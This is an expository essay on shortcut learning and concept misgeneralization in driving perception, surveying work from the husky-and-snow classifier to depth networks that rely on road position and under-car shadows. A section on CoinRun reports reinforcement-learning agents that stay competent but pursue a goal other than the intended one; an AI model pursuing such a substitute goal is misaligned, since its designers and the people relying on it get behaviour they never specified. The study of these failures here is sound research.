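# Shortcut learning in driving perception as evidence about concept misgeneralization

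## What a shortcut is, and what it means for a machine to have the wrong concept

Shortcut learning is a fault of systems that learn from examples. The system gets its answers right by relying on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the examples, and it goes wrong when that feature is missing. The best-known illustration is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the program labelled the animal "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

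Retellings tend to leave out that the classifier in "Why Should I Trust You?" was meant to rely on snow. The researchers picked the 20 training photographs by hand so that snow and wolves would go together, and wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They needed a classifier with a known flaw to test LIME, a method that greys out patches of a picture to work out which ones push a classifier's answer one way or the other. They showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

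The classifier was also trained on only 20 pictures, and its input came from an early layer of a larger image network, the sort that responds more to edges and patches of colour than to whole animals. So the experiment is good evidence that a classifier can rely on snow, but it doesn't show how often classifiers do this when nobody arranges it.

The story has nevertheless been retold as an accident. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects such anecdotes, quotes a 2017 article that presents it that way. The essay is mainly about an older story, in which an army neural network meant to detect tanks learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The versions of that story contradict each other, none can be traced to a primary source, and Branwen concludes that it probably never happened.

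The paper with the husky example also reports an accidental shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using a widely used public dataset. It scored 94% on messages held back from that dataset but 57.3% on web pages they collected about the two subjects, where guessing would give about 50%. LIME's explanations highlighted words like "Posting", which came from message headers and occurred in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them in the atheism group. Removing many of the words that do not carry over to other text lowered the score on held-back messages to 88.6% and raised the score on web pages to 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their scores on held-back messages would have picked the one that did worse on web pages.

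### Shortcuts, cues and intentions

The usual definition of a *shortcut* comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, which is what an ordinary test measures. It fails when the data changes in ways that should not matter, even though the intended rule would still work.

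Their toy example has a small network sorting pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape. The network went by position, and when the experimenters tested it on pictures in which position no longer gave the answer away, its performance dropped to guessing. (A convolutional network, the kind built to treat all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

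A *spurious cue* is the feature a shortcut relies on. It accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in, such as moons in the corners where stars used to be. The *intended category* is the human concept the designers wanted the model to learn.

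Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) state the same idea more formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A correlation between the answer and an input feature is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation holds without exception in the data. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time in front of water than other birds do. Others come from the way people collect data, as when only the photographer who shot the waterbirds signed the pictures. Collectors mostly introduce these through carelessness, but sometimes on purpose, as with the snow behind the wolves.

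Which features are relevant depends on the task and cannot be determined from the data. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's markings would be spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that very few researchers rely on the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, which is a correlation without causation. Researchers instead used four standards, calling a cue spurious because it has nothing to do with the task, because the correlation will not hold in new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm.

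These standards often agree. A well-known pneumonia detector, which both papers discuss, did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that technicians lay beside the patient, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's usual rate. This fails all four standards. Driving has harder cases. Suppose a model recognises a broken-down car mainly by the warning triangle and cones around it. Human drivers use those cues too, and they are relevant and usually reliable. Whether relying on them is a shortcut depends on whether the designers also wanted the model to recognise a broken-down car without cones, and presumably they did.

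### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the conventional design as a chain of stages. The *perception module* takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). It detects and classifies objects, marks out where the car can drive, and estimates where everything is and how fast it is moving. A prediction stage forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. The *planner* uses this information to choose the car's path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

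In a chain like this, the learned categories are mainly in the perception module. Engineers give it a list of labels, such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", with many examples of each, and it learns to apply them. The planner then works from a description of each object's type, position and speed. If a label is wrong or an object is missing, a planner without access to the original images can't detect the error. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count this among the design's weaknesses, since each stage can discard information that a later one needs.

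An *end-to-end driving model* has its perception and planning trained together. It takes in sensor data and outputs either a planned path or the driving controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common training method in which the model first learns to copy human drivers, then practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Their main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

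An "end-to-end" driving system can still use explicit categories. Guan and colleagues observe that many current systems keep intermediate descriptions of objects, maps and occupied space, and train them to serve planning. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that skip perception as a separate step from models that learn tasks such as object detection alongside driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, keeps such categories. By its own account in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the popular contrast between a learned Tesla and a rule-bound Waymo is greatly exaggerated. Sometimes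 a second model in the system may also contain categories. Waymo (2026) describes using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to give its driving system hints about unusual situations, because such models reason well but are too slow to control a car in real time.

A system's design affects what an investigator can find out. If the system has an output named "pedestrian", the investigator can compare that output with the scene. But a single network that turns pixels into steering and braking has no designated part for "stopped vehicle". Its internal activity may represent something like that concept, or it may have learned only that certain kinds of images go with braking.

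### Wrong goals and wrong concepts

The husky classifier only labels pictures, but a system that acts can go wrong in a related way. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

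This is *goal misgeneralization*: a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. The reward was not at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that a correct specification can still produce the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish it from plain incompetence with a formal test. The test compares how probable the system's path τ in the new situation is for a mixture of agents pursuing various goals, p_agt(τ), and for a mixture of devices that pursue nothing, p_dev(τ). If the reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), the system has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to where the goal used to be was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random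 when it started elsewhere. They concede that the calculation is intractable for anything large.

In CoinRun's training levels, running right, running to the wall and running to the coin are all the same behaviour, so training doesn't show which one the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues separated the first two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The same training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in the agent's behaviour and one in its critic. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it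 much more often.

Counting coins alone would have been a poor guide to what the agent had learned. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. Better dodging of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to showing a wrong concept. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had mostly learned the category "yellow" rather than the experimenters' category, "yellow line".

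*Concept misgeneralization* occurs when a learned category matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The phrase appears in a 2023 forum discussion under *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post by the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares. A commenter compared the CoinRun agent with the husky classifier. In training, the classifier can be described as detecting either huskies or snow, but the two descriptions imply different outputs for a picture that contains only one of them. (The commenter had the snow behind the huskies. In the original it was behind the wolves, but the comparison still holds.) The phrase has no more formal origin, and the literature on much of what later sections discuss uses the term "shortcut learning" instead.

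Soares objected that "misgeneralization" suggests the system had a concept and then extended it wrongly, when it may never have had the concept. Others in the discussion replied that the "mis" is only relative to what the programmer intended. The definition above follows their usage, since it requires only that the learned category differ from the intended one and leaves open what, if anything, is happening inside the system.

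### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a car driving at night fails to brake and hits a lorry stopped across its lane. The crash could have any of four causes, and only one of them is concept misgeneralization, even though the car seems to have the wrong concept of a stopped vehicle.

The first possibility is a *wrong category*, in which the perception module learned "vehicle" mostly from cars and lorries seen from behind, and the concept it learned was a pair of tail lights above a dark patch of road. A lorry seen from the side has neither. Establishing this requires changing the suspected cue while leaving the rest of the scene alone, for instance by adding tail lights to the side of a lorry and checking whether the module now detects it. A failure alone shows only that something about the scene mattered, which might have been the lights, the angle or the paint. Even for the husky classifier,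 whose makers built in the flaw deliberately, the description of the cue remained ambiguous: "snow (or light background at the bottom)".

When the problem is *poor input*, the machine's category may be fine. Glare may have washed out the camera image, or the radar return may have been too faint to separate from that of a bridge. Researchers can test this by showing people the same sensor data, at the same resolution and for the same length of time. If people can't find the lorry either, the crash is weak evidence about the machine's concepts. If they can, poor input is less likely to be the explanation but still possible, because people can use other knowledge to interpret a bad image.

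An *ignored category* is one that the perception module reports but the planner doesn't act on. For example, perception might report a stationary lorry and the planner drive on, perhaps because its designers made it discount brief detections so that the car wouldn't brake for false ones. If the system records what perception passes to the planner, investigators can use that record to identify the failure. This is harder with end-to-end models, particularly those with no named outputs. Investigators then have to search the network's internal activity for signs of the lorry, and finding them shows only that the information was present. Soares worries that more capable systems could similarly have a concept without acting on it.

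The remaining case is the *absent category*, where the designers never put the thing on the list of labels. A module that can answer only "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "cyclist" has no right answer for a fallen ladder. If it has no label for a lorry lying on its side, it may mislabel the lorry or leave it out. This isn't misgeneralization, because the designers never set a category for the module to learn. The list of labels and the designers' documents will usually show this without any experiment on the network.

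Real failures can combine these problems. For example, dim light may cause a model to miss vehicles if it recognizes them by their tail lights, even if the same light wouldn't affect a model with the right concept. The problems are also harder to tell apart in a model that learned only by copying human drivers, because nobody gave it a list of labels and the intended category exists only in its designers' expectations.

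An agent's behaviour alone may not show whether it has the wrong category or is ignoring the right one. In CoinRun, an agent that runs straight past a coin in plain view appears to recognise the coin and ignore it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to get such agents to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents using methods based on their internal state kept asking too late, after the mistake. When Trinh and Nguyen looked into why, they found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This suggests that the agent had learned the wrong category, since heading for the right-hand end of the level had worked just as well in training as heading for the coin.

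## Why training data cannot settle which category is learned

A set of training examples rules out some ways of classifying but is consistent with others. For example, suppose engineers train a classifier to tell two kinds of road sign apart, using equal numbers of each. The signs carry different pictures, which are legible in 80% of the images and illegible in the other 20% because of glare or distance. One kind of sign stands mostly in fields and the other mostly among buildings, so the background also predicts the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the picture is legible.

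A classifier that uses the picture, and guesses when the picture is illegible, gets the legible 80% right plus half of the remaining 20%, for a total of 90%. A classifier that falls back on the background instead of guessing gets 80% plus 95% of the remaining 20%, or 99%. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95%. The table also shows the same classifiers' accuracy on signs whose backgrounds predict no better than chance, and on signs whose backgrounds usually mislead.

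| Rule | Background right 95% of the time | Background right 50% of the time | Background right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone, guessing when illegible | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Picture, with background as fallback | 99% | 90% | 81% |
| Background alone | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Within the training data, using the background is sensible. Anyone who had only these images and wanted to be right as often as possible would use the picture and fall back on the background, and would rank the rule closest to what the engineers meant last. The fallback lowers accuracy only where backgrounds mislead, not where they are uninformative, and even where they mislead it gets 81% right, compared with 5% for the background alone. How a classifier combines the background with the picture therefore matters a good deal, as does whether it uses the background at all.

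You can't tell from an ordinary test score which category a classifier has learned. A classifier that scores 95% on new images from the same source may be using only the background. Another could also score 95% by recognizing the object in every legible picture, using the background for five in nine of the illegible ones, and guessing the rest. On images with misleading backgrounds, the first classifier would score 5% and the second 85%. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a history exam in which a student who learned the chapter by rote gets a better grade than one who tried to understand it.

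### Equal scores, different rules

The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which begins with an epidemic model that involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate, but not β or D separately. A disease that spreads fast with a short infectious period can therefore fit the early counts as well as one that spreads slowly with a long infectious period, yet their predicted peaks can differ by orders of magnitude. Counts from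 later in the epidemic would help distinguish the two, but more early counts would not.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring rule must use the spurious cue. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so a classifier that ignored them would score worse. The invented signs also have a structural conflict, since the fallback rule scores nine points higher than the picture alone. However, if structural conflict fully explained the failures, classifiers trained the same way should all fail the same way.

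To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights, among other things. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have been a reliable way to find the one that handled corruption best. Thirty larger networks that shared the same pretraining showed the same pattern, although the increase in spread was smaller on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

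These spreads are small compared with the drop that all the copies showed. Chance in training can explain why one copy scored a few points higher than another on pixelated images, but not why the average fell from 76% to 20%. Explaining that drop requires looking at what the copies had in common, such as their data, architecture and training method.

Another of their experiments measured reliance on a known cue, the stereotypical link between gender and profession. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. All 100 had test scores between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated "she" or "he" with various professions, and compared the results with the actual share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. In a second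 task, judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same training procedure had thus produced models with nearly the same test scores, some of which relied on gender much more than others.

### Why networks prefer some cues to others

When several rules fit the data, something else has to select among them. One candidate is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had often seen this bias as a benefit, because it might explain why large networks don't just memorise their examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines its drawbacks, and measures how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative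 ones below, but four are needed if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

They then built datasets in which they knew every feature. In one, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. A network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, but four kinds of image network trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs didn't change the networks' answers or their confidence, whereas shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

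Simplicity bias can lead a network to rely on a simple feature even when complex features predict the answer better, not only when they predict it equally well. Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that could predict the answer 95% of the time and many complex ones that could each predict it perfectly. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100%, but networks trained with it used only that feature and scored about 95%. The equivalent for the invented signs would be a classifier that uses only the background even though 99% accuracy is achievable.

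Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a small network on stylised data and conjectured that it extends to natural data. The difficulty is that nobody has a general definition of a "feature". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give this as the reason such experiments used partly artificial images, whose features are easier to specify.

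*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A small badge on a lorry might be highly predictive but barely available, while the colour of the whole scene might be easy to extract but barely predictive.

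Their synthetic data had a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input. Some use of a less reliable cue can be statistically correct, as the 99% rule shows, so they compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance on the shortcut as bias. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the more predictive core feature. The bias grew as they added layers, and it was small in networks whose units simply add up their inputs.

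They also derived a formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and *μ* a quantity that rises with its predictivity. The difference between the network's sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 then has the same sign as

*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂².

The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of *a* and *μ*, so a less predictive cue can have more influence if it is sufficiently available. The derivation relies on several approximations, including very little noise in the data, and real vision networks are much deeper. But Hermann and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. As they made the background more predictive, a standard image network did worse on birds shown against the wrong background, and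 its performance fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped, which is direct evidence that its size and colour had made it available.

### More data, and more exceptions

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is hard to define mathematically, and lists several rival ideas of what makes a feature simple. A simple feature might be one that varies slowly across the input, is easy to read off an untrained network, or has a short description as a computer program. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right answer, so in practice the two properties are not fully separate.

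Researchers also dispute where the preference for simple rules comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions, which would mean that training isn't the source. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the preference starts to disappear in some deep networks when their weights vary widely enough, although engineers rarely use such settings.

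Anyone collecting driving data needs to know whether a network can stop relying on a shortcut once it has learned it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts the answer on its own. A third input, the spurious cue, matches the answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

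They proved that a small network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. The network soon becomes confident about the many examples that fit the cue. Because training works by correcting errors, learning then slows while the network has only weakly learned the real rule. If exceptions are rare enough (formally, if λ shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows), the trained network gets nearly every ordinary example right and nearly every exception wrong. This happens even with enough data that the network would learn the real rule if the cue were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that when λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule too, but keeps the cue in a separate group of units.

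*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) finds that the same slowdown can help. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce little further correction, so the few exceptions have more influence on training and can push a capable model towards the real rule. The two accounts are compatible if the number of exceptions decides the outcome. That would also fit the CoinRun experiment, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Exceptions do not guarantee that a network learns the real rule, however. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a very large network may memorise them one by one and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

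More data of the same kind does not always favour the intended rule either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

*L* + *N* × *c*,

where *L* is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of examples and *c* is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions for one example. With little data, *L* dominates and a simple rule wins. With a lot of data, the most accurate rule wins, however complicated it is. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the amounts of data at which the theory predicted a switch between features had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which networks actually switched. The networks changed over gradually, though, while the theory has them jump.

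For the invented signs, correcting a rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per image if the rule uses the background alone, 0.20 if it uses the picture alone and 0.06 if it uses the picture with the background as a fallback. If the rules themselves take 100, 1,000 and 1,100 bits to describe, the background alone needs the fewest total bits up to about 4,400 images, and the combination needs the fewest beyond that. The picture alone never needs the fewest, so collecting more images would lead away from the worst rule but not to the one the engineers intended.

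If the extra cue is complicated enough, a network can rely on the intended rule until it has more data. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to their digits. These predicted the answer well, but a network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use them. Networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on more.

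### Has the detector made a mistake?

The rule a network learned is hard to discover, and philosophers have also found a difficulty with assuming that there is a definite rule to discover. Suppose a detector fires at stop signs and also at pictures of stop signs, such as one on a billboard. Everything it has done fits the description of a stop-sign detector that is wrong about pictures, but also that of a detector of "stop signs or pictures of stop signs" that has been right every time.

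This is the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against theories in which a mental state means whatever causes it. Such theories leave no room for error, because anything that triggers the state becomes part of its meaning. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post about interpreting neural networks, uses the example of someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. If a state means only what it carries information about, this one means "horse, or cow at night", and the observer was correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with this problem.

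Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. On this view, errors depend on correct uses and not the other way round. Pictures set off a stop sign detector only because real signs do, but real signs would set it off even if pictures didn't, so its response means "stop sign". Whether this asymmetry holds for a trained network depends on which change one imagines. Engineers could have trained the network to reject pictures and still accept signs, which supports the asymmetry. But in the finished network, a sign and a good picture of it may set off the detector through the same pattern of pixels, in which case neither response depends on the other.

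Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed to function instead. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function through learning. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) retells the standard illustration, in which a frog shoots its tongue at black dots on a screen. Evolution selected certain neurons because they helped frogs catch flies, so when those neurons respond to dots, they misrepresent the dots as flies.

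Fodor objected in 1990 that function does not determine meaning, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses his objection in applying theories that base meaning on function to AI. The flies that the frog's ancestors caught were also small, dark and moving, so selection favoured neurons that responded to small dark moving things, such as a dot on a screen, as much as neurons that responded to flies. The same underspecification occurs in training. If every stop sign in the training data was also a red octagon with the word STOP on it, training selected the detector equally for responding to stop signs and for responding to red octagons with that word.

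In Millikan's version, what a state means depends on whatever uses it. In a car, that is the planner, which brakes when the detector fires. Braking does its job only if there is a real sign, so the detection means "real stop sign" and the billboard causes a false alarm. This answer is clear, but it comes from the detector's role in the car. If the same network were used in a program that searches photo collections for stop signs, finding the billboard would be a success. The network's weights would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by examining them.

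Whether the failure is concept misgeneralization depends on which answer is correct. If the detector learned the wider category, it applied that category correctly, and the failure is concept misgeneralization because the learned category differs from the intended one. If it learned "stop sign", the learned and intended categories match, and the billboard caused an ordinary recognition error, like that of a driver who briefly mistakes a good picture of a stop sign for a real one. If the engineers' purpose alone determines the category, the learned category is the intended one by definition, so concept misgeneralization can never happen.

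Anyone who calls a failure concept misgeneralization is therefore assuming that a category depends at least partly on what the network responds to. That assumption is reasonable for safety work, because experimenters can measure responses. They can also collect evidence about whether the network made an error or learned a wider category. If the detector stops firing once the car is close enough for the billboard's edge to show, the earlier firing looks like an error that better information corrected. If it keeps firing at every distance and angle, "stop signs or pictures of them" is the better description of the category. The philosophical question remains open. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher's blog post, recalls three colleagues who held that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, and disagrees with them about whether the attempts had failed.

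### What theory leaves to experiment

In most of these results, the researchers knew the competing cues because they had put them there. Nobody has a list of the competing cues in images from a car's cameras. The images alone also don't determine a cue's availability, which depends on the network and its earlier training too. For example, Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn, which could weaken a shortcut that a network trained from scratch would take.

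Theory gives good reason to expect that driving models will pick up cues that are both predictive and easy to extract, and that tests on data similar to the training data will miss some of them. But theory alone can't establish whether a particular model recognises lorries by their tail lights, or what fraction of models do. Answering those questions requires experiments on real systems that test suspected cues, such as the background of a traffic sign, or a car's own past speed in a model trained to copy human drivers.

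## Controlled experiments on what driving perception relies on

Experimenters can test whether a network relies on a cue by changing that cue, leaving the rest of the image alone and checking whether the output changes. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) did this with four published networks that estimate the distance to everything in a photograph. All four were trained on KITTI, a public collection of images recorded from a car. One learned from pairs of cameras, two from video, and one partly from measured distances.

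A single photograph doesn't record distance, so such a network has to infer it. Van Dijk and de Croon expected two cues to matter in images like KITTI's. One is apparent size. If an object is really *H* metres tall and takes up *h* pixels, its distance is

*Z* = *fH*/*h*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The other cue is vertical position, since things standing farther away on a flat road appear closer to the horizon. If the camera is *Y* metres above the road, the horizon is at height *y*ₕ in the image and the object touches the road at height *y* (counting pixels downwards), the distance is

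*Z* = *fY*/(*y* − *y*ₕ).

If a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.65 metres above the road, and a car's wheels meet the road 60 pixels below the horizon, the position formula puts the car 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres away. The size formula gives the same distance if the car is 1.5 metres tall and spans 54.5 pixels vertically. The two cues agree in ordinary images, so accuracy on those images can't show which cue a network uses.

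Van Dijk and de Croon edited KITTI images so that an object's size and vertical position sometimes implied different distances. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of some images and pasted them into empty spots in others, such as a free lane. In one set, they shrank the car and moved it towards the horizon, as if it were up to three times as far away. In another, they moved it without shrinking it, and in a third, they shrank it but kept its wheels at the same point on the road.

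When both position and size changed, three of the networks gave about the right distance and one overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four were still roughly right. When only the size changed, none of their distance estimates changed, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size. On a flat road, an unchanged estimate would be correct for a toy car at that spot, so the result shows which cue the networks used but not that they were wrong to use it.

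### Tilted cameras and missing shadows

The position formula gives the right distance only if the network uses the correct horizon position, which changes in the image whenever the car pitches or the road slopes. On 1,892 unaltered KITTI images, van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon with the one implied by the distances from MonoDepth, the network trained on images from pairs of cameras. When the true horizon shifted by 10 pixels, MonoDepth's shifted by about 6 (a slope of 0.60). The correlation was only 0.50, and the lidar measurements of the true horizon might have contained errors, so they also cropped images at different heights to imitate a tilt of two or three degrees. All four networks underestimated this shift too, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed with it.

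In the worked example, a tilt of 0.8 degrees moves the horizon by about 10 pixels. A network that didn't correct for the tilt would put the car at 17.0 or 23.8 metres instead of 19.8, depending on the direction of the tilt. One that corrected 60% of the tilt would put it at 18.6 or 21.2 metres. The error grows with distance. With no correction, a car 40 metres away would appear at 30 or 60 metres. These figures assume that a network applies the formula exactly, which the experiments don't establish.

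When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road in images, MonoDepth's distance map showed flat road in their place. So the network needs more than the point where an object touches the road to place kinds of objects absent from its training data. To find out what cars had that the fridge and dog lacked, they removed parts of a car one at a time. MonoDepth still detected a car with its middle cut out. When they removed the bottom edge, it detected only the sides, as two thin objects.

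This made them suspect that MonoDepth relies on the dark shadow under a car, which is in nearly every KITTI image that has a car in it. They tested shapes with bottom edges of varying brightness and thickness. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was on average within 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge didn't have this effect, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they painted shadows under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, but it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

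The shadow experiment is unusually good evidence about a cue because adding the cue to an object the network had missed was enough to make the network detect it, but the experiment covers only one network. Van Dijk and de Croon also did not establish why their networks favoured vertical position over size. KITTI's camera never changes, which makes vertical position very reliable, but convolutional networks might also favour position because of their design.

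A 2023 study repeated these tests on DPT, a depth network built partly on the transformer architecture that language models use. DPT also relied on where an object touches the road, but less heavily than MonoDepth did, and apparent size affected its answers. It followed camera tilt better than MonoDepth and detected the fridge without a painted shadow. But DPT was trained on a larger and more varied set of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

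### Newer networks and other cameras

A network that judges distance by vertical position should misjudge it when the camera is mounted higher. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator with detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car from a single image. The detectors were trained with the camera at the height of a passenger car, then tested with it 0.76 metres higher, about where it would sit on a lorry. The score of one detector, GUP Net, fell from 53.8% to 7.2%. The same detector scored 62.3% when trained at the greater height, so the higher view wasn't harder in itself.

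The detector still recognised cars when the camera height changed. Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of its output with the true values, and once they supplied the true position of each car, the score rose to 80.7%, close to the 82.4% that the same substitution gave at the original height. The direction of the errors also fits a detector that judges distance by how low a car appears in the image. Raising the camera moves cars down the image, and the detector then placed them too near, while lowering the camera made it place them too far away.

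The size of the errors fits less well. After such a change, a network that rigidly applied the position formula for a camera at 1.65 metres would put the car from the worked example at 13.6 metres instead of 19.8. GUP Net's distances were too short by only 0.63 metres on average, so it probably also used information that doesn't depend on camera height. The score fell so far because a box counts only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%, and for a car four metres long, an error of 0.63 metres alone reduces the overlap to 73%. With a looser overlap requirement, the score fell from 76.5% to 41.0%.

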